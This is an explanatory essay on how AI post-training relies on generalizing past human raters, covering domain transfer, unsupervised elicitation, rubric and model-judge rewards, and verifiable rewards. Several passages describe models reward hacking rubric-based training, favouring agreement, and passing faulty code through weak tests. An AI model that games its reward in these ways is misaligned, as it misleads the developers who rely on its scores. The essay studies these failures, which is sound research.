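People can judge work on some hard tasks. Ansh Radhakrishnan gives the example of cryptography, which may be just as difficult as research on the safety of very advanced AI. People have made more progress on cryptography, so they can evaluate work on it better. He suggests training AI systems on hard subjects that people can supervise reliably, and hoping that the training carries over to equally hard subjects that they can't. This is domain generalization rather than generalization from easy tasks to hard ones.

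Radhakrishnan expects transfer between domains to be easier, but calls this an intuition that is "far from guaranteed". It depends on how similar the domains are. He has in mind a move from cryptography to another part of computer science. For a move from cryptography to population ethics, he would probably expect the change of domain to be the harder step.

Developers using RLHF therefore don't have to rely only on prompts that ordinary raters find easy. A test suite can identify correct solutions to very difficult programming problems, and developers can hope that a model trained on them also improves at difficult legal questions.

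There is some evidence for such transfer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on only mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, rose from 26.5 to 64.2. Finetuning on written mathematics solutions instead left the score at 25.5. But a pretrained model is poor at chat partly because it doesn't reliably answer the question, and practice at answering any kind of question may correct that, so the jump doesn't show that the model learned from mathematics how to judge what people want in an essay.

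Other results suggest that a change of domain can be a bigger obstacle than an increase in difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, transfer to a different representation of the same task was harder than transfer to larger problems in the original representation. In the preference experiments with 8-billion-parameter students, most of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar datasets came from the change of dataset, and little came from the weak labels. A reward model may therefore misjudge an easy question of an unfamiliar kind even if it handles harder questions of a familiar kind.

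### What correct answers can't measure

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers, which makes the results easy to score but means people have already solved the hard questions. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

A high score on solved questions also doesn't show whether a model is honest. The direct translator and the human simulator from the vault example would give the same answer to a college physics question that experts have settled. If the experts are wrong, a benchmark that relies on them will score the honest answer as a mistake.

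Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well various methods identify the truth when the text also contains another feature that is salient to a model. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they took one correct and one incorrect solution and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The methods for identifying the correct solution included a linear probe trained to recognize truth from simple comparisons of numbers. Adding the character's agreement lowered most methods' accuracy by over ten percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that agreement has a larger effect because it is more salient to the model.

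The probe trained on easy comparisons also failed on statements by politicians. The task was to judge whether a statement was factually correct, but the probe's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The same was true of almost every other method. The methods were also overconfident on questions without a correct answer, and their confidence was about as high for political opinions as for solutions to mathematics problems.

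Training on easy tasks helped somewhat in these tests. With Llama 3.1 70B, the same kind of probe ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones 87% of the time, although it had been trained only on number comparisons. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the figure was 67%. Canavan and colleagues tested probes and prompts, so their results don't show how a reward model trained on thousands of careful ratings would behave. But raters also tend to favor agreement, and when the true answer to an easy prompt is also the agreeable one, that prompt can't teach a reward model which to prefer when the two differ on harder prompts.

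Preferences pose a different problem because they often have no correct answer. A rater may want a short, friendly reply to a question about cooking. It isn't clear what that preference implies for a 40-page legal opinion, and raters who have never needed one may not know. Without agreed labels for the hard case, nobody can calculate SGR.

Long tasks involve a bigger jump than any in these studies. The hardest GSM8K problems take 11 steps, but an agent may take hundreds. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes ten steps without error 90% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Agents can correct the mistakes they notice, but short tasks provide little practice at finding an error made hours earlier. Researchers could test this transfer by training on half-hour programming tasks and testing on ones that take several days. They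 would still need a reliable way to check the solutions to the longer tasks.

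## How much current post-training depends on generalizing past raters

Post-training depends on generalizing past raters to the extent that a model would be worse if it did no better than its labels wherever raters judge badly, with its training otherwise unchanged.

As a rough formula, let $s$ be the share of prompts on which raters' opinions determine the reward, and $m$ the share of those prompts that raters judge badly. On the badly judged prompts, let $a$ be how often the labels favour the right answer and $b$ how often the trained model gives it. Then

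$$\text{dependence} = s\,m\,(b-a).$$

Suppose raters decide the reward on half of the prompts and judge a fifth of those badly. On the badly judged prompts, the labels favour the right answer 40% of the time and the model gives it 70% of the time. The dependence is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the model's rate of right answers would be three percentage points lower if it couldn't do better than its labels. If post-training as a whole had added 40 points, this would be 7.5% of the gain. The modest version of the weak-to-strong view holds if the dependence is above zero, but the strong version holds only if it is a large share of the gain.

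The formula is crude because it treats prompts as separate. A model that copied every wrong label might repeat the same mistakes on other prompts, which would make the true dependence larger. But a model may be right where its labels are wrong because it was already right before training, or because it learned the answer from training on unit tests. In those cases, $b-a$ overstates how much generalizing past raters contributed.

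A large dependence also wouldn't show that developers need the doubtful ratings, since they might get an equally good model by discarding them.

### Why no developer has published this number

No developer is known to have measured how much a released model's post-training depends on generalizing past its raters. Measuring this requires correct answers to the prompts on which raters fail. A developer who obtains such answers, for example by paying specialists to re-rate a sample, has good reason to train on them.

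The imaginary model is also hard to build. No setting makes a model copy its labels on some prompts without affecting its behaviour elsewhere. A developer could train longer on the bad labels until the model fitted them, but this would probably change its other answers too. The developer would also have to pay for a second training run, which would produce a worse model with no commercial value.

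When OpenAI used CriticGPT to audit ChatGPT's training data, it found hundreds of errors in answers that raters had called flawless. OpenAI could get a rougher estimate by checking how often a reward model trained on the original labels agrees with the corrected labels instead. This would estimate $b-a$ for the reward model, though not for the assistant. OpenAI has not reported such a test.

Developers do disclose something about $s$, the share of the reward that comes from raters, and it seems to have fallen.

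### Where the reward comes from

Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference ratings, according to figures cited in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Three years later, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a very different training process. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

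DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, finetuning each one and then applying reinforcement learning with GRPO. Where an answer is easy to verify, rules or test cases determine the reward. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model itself judges the answers using a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer), which replaces the conventional reward model DeepSeek used before. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to answer and to judge.

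DeepSeek claims that this works better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", because the model uses its own reasoning to generalize across complex tasks. It doesn't say how many annotations it used, and its description of the method doesn't compare it with a conventional reward model. If the claim is right, $s$ is small when we count only the answers that people rated. But each rating now influences the judge's verdicts on many more answers, so a mistaken rating could affect more of them. With so few ratings to buy, DeepSeek could also afford to have specialists make them.

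DeepSeek then combines more than ten specialists into one model by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate its teachers. The student writes its own answers, and training minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the student's word probabilities are from the specialist's. It is zero when they match. Nothing in this objective rewards the student for improving on its teachers, so it probably also learns whatever bad habits they picked up from flawed judgments.

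Other open developers use similar mixtures. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team describes training a trillion-parameter model in real and simulated environments. The team combines verifiable rewards with a rubric-based reward, for which the model evaluates its own outputs. *K2-Think* (2025), a report on a different model, describes using nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. That is almost three times as many prompts as OpenAI had raters label for InstructGPT's reward model. K2-Think's developers say they used verifiable rewards to avoid some of the cost and complexity of RLHF.

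Some open pipelines still use human comparisons. Nemotron-Cascade, for example, has an RLHF stage. The number of prompts of each kind doesn't show how much each kind changed the model. Estimating $s$ properly would require removing a source of reward and retraining.

Closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish how many human comparisons they use, who makes them, or how much weight the comparisons get relative to automatic checks. Some information appears in research papers. In 2025 Anthropic had human labels for mathematics, code and chat that its researchers called production-grade, and in 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested their weak-to-strong method on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. So the company evidently still collected human judgments or kept old ones, but neither paper gives their share in training a released Claude model.

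Each source of reward requires a different kind of generalization.

| Source of reward | What people supply | Generalization it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Choices between outputs | From rated outputs to unrated ones, and past raters' mistakes where they judge badly |
| Specialist demonstrations | Worked answers | From the demonstrated tasks to other tasks |
| Rubrics | Criteria, or reference answers from which a model writes criteria | From the listed criteria to overall quality |
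| Model-written judgments | A few ratings, or the ratings that trained the judge | From those ratings and from pretraining to new answers |
| Verifiable rewards | Known answers and tests | From tasks with a check to tasks without one |

### Rubrics and model judges

People may write very little of a rubric themselves. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes the criteria. The researchers tell it to treat the reference answer as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive. Each criterion has a weight and belongs to one of four categories. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, important ones cover reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls cover common mistakes.

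A rubric can fail because of what it leaves out. A rubric for a medical question might give five points for the right diagnosis, three for explaining the evidence and one for brevity. An answer that does all this but also recommends a dangerous dose gets full marks if the rubric has no penalty for dangerous doses. A more careful judge wouldn't help, because the judge would already be applying the rubric correctly.

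*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this pattern in real training. Strong AI judges using the rubric preferred the model after reinforcement learning, while those without the rubric preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. The failure resembles what happens when human raters reward length, because in both cases training exploits a systematic error in the reward.

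Human comparisons can also enter training through the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used human preferences to train a model that writes a separate rubric for each research question. AI agents trained with these rubrics wrote reports that scored higher on the benchmark than those of agents trained with general rubrics written by people or with rubrics written by GPT-5. The comparison didn't include question-specific rubrics written by people, so it doesn't show that the model writes them better than people would. Someone who examined only the final stage of this pipeline would see no human ratings, even though ratings had determined what the rubrics reward.

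A model used as a judge may similarly inherit raters' limits. In one experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and took the majority of ten verdicts on each pair. A Llama model finetuned on these labels reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 65.5% when finetuned on human labels and 68.0% when finetuned on labels Llama had produced itself. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's judgment of helpfulness may be limited by the human data in its own post-training. Two similar scores are weak evidence for this, but if it is true, replacing raters with a model wouldn't necessarily remove their mistakes.

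DeepSeek's approach adds the risk that the model makes an error when writing an answer and misses the same error when judging it. If it mistakes an unsafe drug for a safe one, it will recommend the drug and then approve the recommendation.

### Whether verifiable rewards end the dependence

Unit tests aren't affected by fatigue or a bias toward longer answers, and they can verify a program that no rater could follow. If every reward came from such checks, $s$ would be zero and there would be no raters to generalize past. Recent open models come close to this in mathematics and competitive programming.

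Most tasks have no such check, however, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues note. Nobody can run a test on a legal opinion, a diagnosis of an unusual patient or advice to a friend. Practice on checkable tasks might make a model better at these too, but the improvement would then come from transfer between tasks rather than generalization past raters.

This change helps developers, because a model that transfers from mathematics to law has no wrong labels on law to overcome. By the definition above, such transfer does not depend on generalizing past raters. But developers are still relying on the model to do well on tasks where nobody has checked the result, and the experiments on easy-to-hard training suggest that a change of subject can be a bigger obstacle than an increase in difficulty.

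Developers' choices suggest that they don't consider transfer from checkable tasks enough. DeepSeek has many checkable tasks and still built a rubric-guided judge for the others, and the Kimi Team combined verifiable rewards with self-evaluation. If training on checkable tasks alone produced good essays and good advice, neither would have needed the extra reward. DeepSeek does rely on some transfer in the judge, because it expects the model's reasoning skills to improve its verdicts.

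Researchers also dispute how much verifiable rewards teach a model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues, who let models attempt each problem many times and counted a success if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, pretrained models matched or beat models trained with verifiable rewards. That suggests the rewards mostly make a model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. If so, training on mathematics might still improve legal work by encouraging careful reasoning in general, but it wouldn't supply legal judgment that the model lacks.

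Checks make mistakes as well. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 5% of faulty ones. If 30% of the model's attempts at a problem are correct, then

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.05} \approx 0.90$$

of the programs that pass are correct. On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are correct, the figure falls to 17%. The tests are just as strict in both cases, but there are many more faulty programs for them to let through. A verifiable reward can therefore become a weak supervisor on the hardest problems, and its errors are systematic, since the same untested cases go unnoticed every time.

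### Training an assistant without ratings

If a developer could do without human ratings altogether, neither the ratings nor any generalization past them could be very important. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* contains the most direct test of whether a developer can.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues' method, called internal coherence maximization, searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest value of

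$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D).$$

$P(D)$ is high when the pretrained model can predict each label confidently from all the others, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Without $I(D)$, the search could succeed by giving every example the same label, because identical labels would be very easy to predict.

The paper illustrates this with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The claims in each pair contradict each other, so they can't both be accepted. A model trained on a great deal of human text will also predict that someone who prefers honesty prefers correct code, so choosing those two claims together scores well. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, occasionally accepting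 a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck.

In the main test, Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, following the instruction to prefer the more helpful, harmless and honest one. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-grade human labels, then trained an assistant against each for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants had similar average scores, and the one trained without human labels did better on chat.

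The scores came from Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, not from people or answer keys. Human ratings probably helped train that reward model, although the paper doesn't say so. If the reward model shares a mistake with the pretrained model, such as favoring confident answers, the unsupervised assistant could score highly for making it.

A separate test of the reward models gives less support for training without human ratings. On RewardBench, a public benchmark in which one of two responses is known to be better, the reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet was more accurate on average when trained on 5,000 human labels than when trained without them. The advantage was clearest on a set of difficult chat comparisons and a set of mathematics problems. Most of the reward models did little better than chance there, but the human-supervised Sonnet model reached 66%. With the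 smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method without human labels did slightly better than human supervision. This agrees with an earlier report from the same project, *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), in which a Haiku assistant trained without human labels outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

The usual form of the elicitation argument implies the reverse, that human labels should matter less as the model's own knowledge grows. One explanation is that the labels contained information that even Claude 4 Sonnet lacked, as people who think raters are competent would expect. Another is that the labels on these hard sets were poor and the stronger model generalized past them. If Anthropic published the accuracy of the human labels, we could tell these explanations apart, because a reward model has generalized past its labels only if it is more accurate than they are.

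In one experiment that measured people's accuracy directly, Wen, Ankner and colleagues recruited five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Judged against the bloggers' own descriptions of themselves, the guesses were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the 48 pairs used as training examples. The method without human labels reached about 80%, as good as training on the correct answers, while prompting the model with the human labels did much worse. Weak supervision by real people seems to have failed here to draw out the model's ability, but by the earlier rule for random errors, 48 labels with an accuracy of 53.8% are worth less than one correct label. The experiment is therefore little evidence of what would happen with thousands of ratings that are right three quarters of the time.

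The researchers also constructed a task that the method couldn't do. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model, which had no way to infer this rule, labelled the poems no better than chance. Real preferences also include arbitrary decisions, such as how blunt an assistant should be or how much it should hedge. People have to supply this information, though perhaps in written instructions instead of thousands of ratings. Wen, Ankner and colleagues expect that people would still write the principles for an assistant to follow and check that it had interpreted them as intended.

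### Later tests of unsupervised elicitation

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the method to moral judgments. The researchers used 4,000 examples that a model had labelled for itself to train a reward model, which was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, close to one trained on human labels. But accuracy here means agreement with an existing set of moral verdicts, so a pretrained model that reproduces common moral opinion would score well even where that opinion is wrong.

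In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked why the method had worked so well on the original public datasets, and found that much simpler methods came close. On the helpfulness comparisons, a single prompt example with a randomly chosen label brought the pretrained model within one percentage point of its accuracy with several correctly labelled examples. Since a random label doesn't indicate which response is better, the example must have helped by showing the model what kind of question it was answering. This is strong evidence for elicitation, but it also means that the dataset is a poor test of what ratings contribute. Correct labels mattered more in mathematics, where accuracy stopped at about 61% with random labels and rose to about 68% with correct ones.

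Correct labels also helped more in large numbers. The mathematics and helpfulness datasets had more than ten times as many labelled examples as the original experiments used, and using them all raised accuracy by about ten points when the labels were correct. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. A comparison with only a few thousand labels can therefore make ratings seem less necessary than they are at the scale of a commercial model.

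Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original method too. On the helpfulness data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. They also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts, which may have lowered some of the reported scores. (With such a space after "The capital of France is", Llama continued with a distance from Spain instead of "Paris".)

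The datasets are also unusually convenient because they contain roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, which real data may not. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, to test what happens when almost all the unlabelled training examples are safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, none of the unsupervised methods ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. They also tried combining several predictors and adding training on easy labelled tasks, but neither reliably solved the problems they had found.

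For ordinary chat, ratings seem to contribute less than descriptions of RLHF suggest. They contribute more when comparisons are difficult or when developers want something the model wouldn't select on its own.

### Why separate weak-to-strong methods stayed out of production

In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced several methods for improving weak-to-strong generalization. No major developer has since announced using one to train a released model, although closed laboratories could be doing so without disclosing it.

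These methods have also become harder to distinguish from ordinary practice. Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which the developer ignores the weak labels. DeepSeek's judge, which uses the model's own reasoning to extend a few human ratings, is close to this. Developers may have adopted part of the idea because it saves money on ratings, without describing it as a way to overcome raters' mistakes.

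Ordinary training may already capture most of the gain, which could explain why the dedicated methods didn't catch on. EleutherAI suggested this after failing to improve on plain training with small open models, and the half-point gain in Anthropic's production test is consistent with it.

This explanation doesn't fit preference data very well. When Burns and colleagues used plain training on ChatGPT's comparisons, students recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap. On the language tests, their confidence loss improved greatly on plain training when the supervisor was much smaller than the student. An assistant trained without human labels also did better on chat than one trained with them, which shouldn't have happened if ordinary training on those labels had already drawn out all of Claude 4 Sonnet's knowledge of good chat responses.

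The other explanation is that the methods were too unreliable. Burns and colleagues, who developed them, wrote at the time that none worked consistently in all settings and that they were proofs of concept, not "practical solutions we recommend deploying today". For example, the chain of successively larger models produced a large improvement only in chess, and the confidence loss lowered accuracy on some of the language tests. They also pointed out that a working method would be useful even before superhuman models existed, because developers could align models with cheaper, weaker supervision. Developers therefore had a financial reason to adopt a method that worked.

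Anthropic met similar difficulties in later work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues observe that the methods their AI agents discovered tend to exploit features of one dataset and one pair of models. They add that a production method must also run efficiently on the company's hardware and fit its existing systems. The original version of internal coherence maximization is also hard to scale, because the computing it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model, so 5,000 examples would take about 380 times as long. The original also labels examples one at a time, and all the labelled examples must fit into the text that the model can read at once. Production examples can be too long for that, so Anthropic used a modified version for its assistant.

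Unreliability is the better-supported explanation, at least for preference data. Anthropic's production test can't show which explanation is right, because a half-point gain is consistent with both.

Such small gains are also hard to detect. Suppose two reward models are each right about 75% of the time, with accuracies half a percentage point apart. A developer who tests them on separate samples needs about 60,000 comparisons per model for the difference to be twice its standard error. The number rises to about 150,000 if the test labels come from raters who are right 84% of the time and err at random. Testing both models on the same comparisons would reduce these numbers, perhaps considerably.

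Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the raters make the same mistakes, because a reward model that learned to correct those mistakes would score worse against the raters' labels. A developer can avoid this by having specialists or hidden tests supply the answers, but only for tasks that specialists or tests can judge. On other tasks, a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious harm, as Canavan and colleagues warn about unsupervised methods. An improvement would be just as hard to notice, and a developer who chose between methods by their agreement with raters would pick the one that copied the raters' mistakes.
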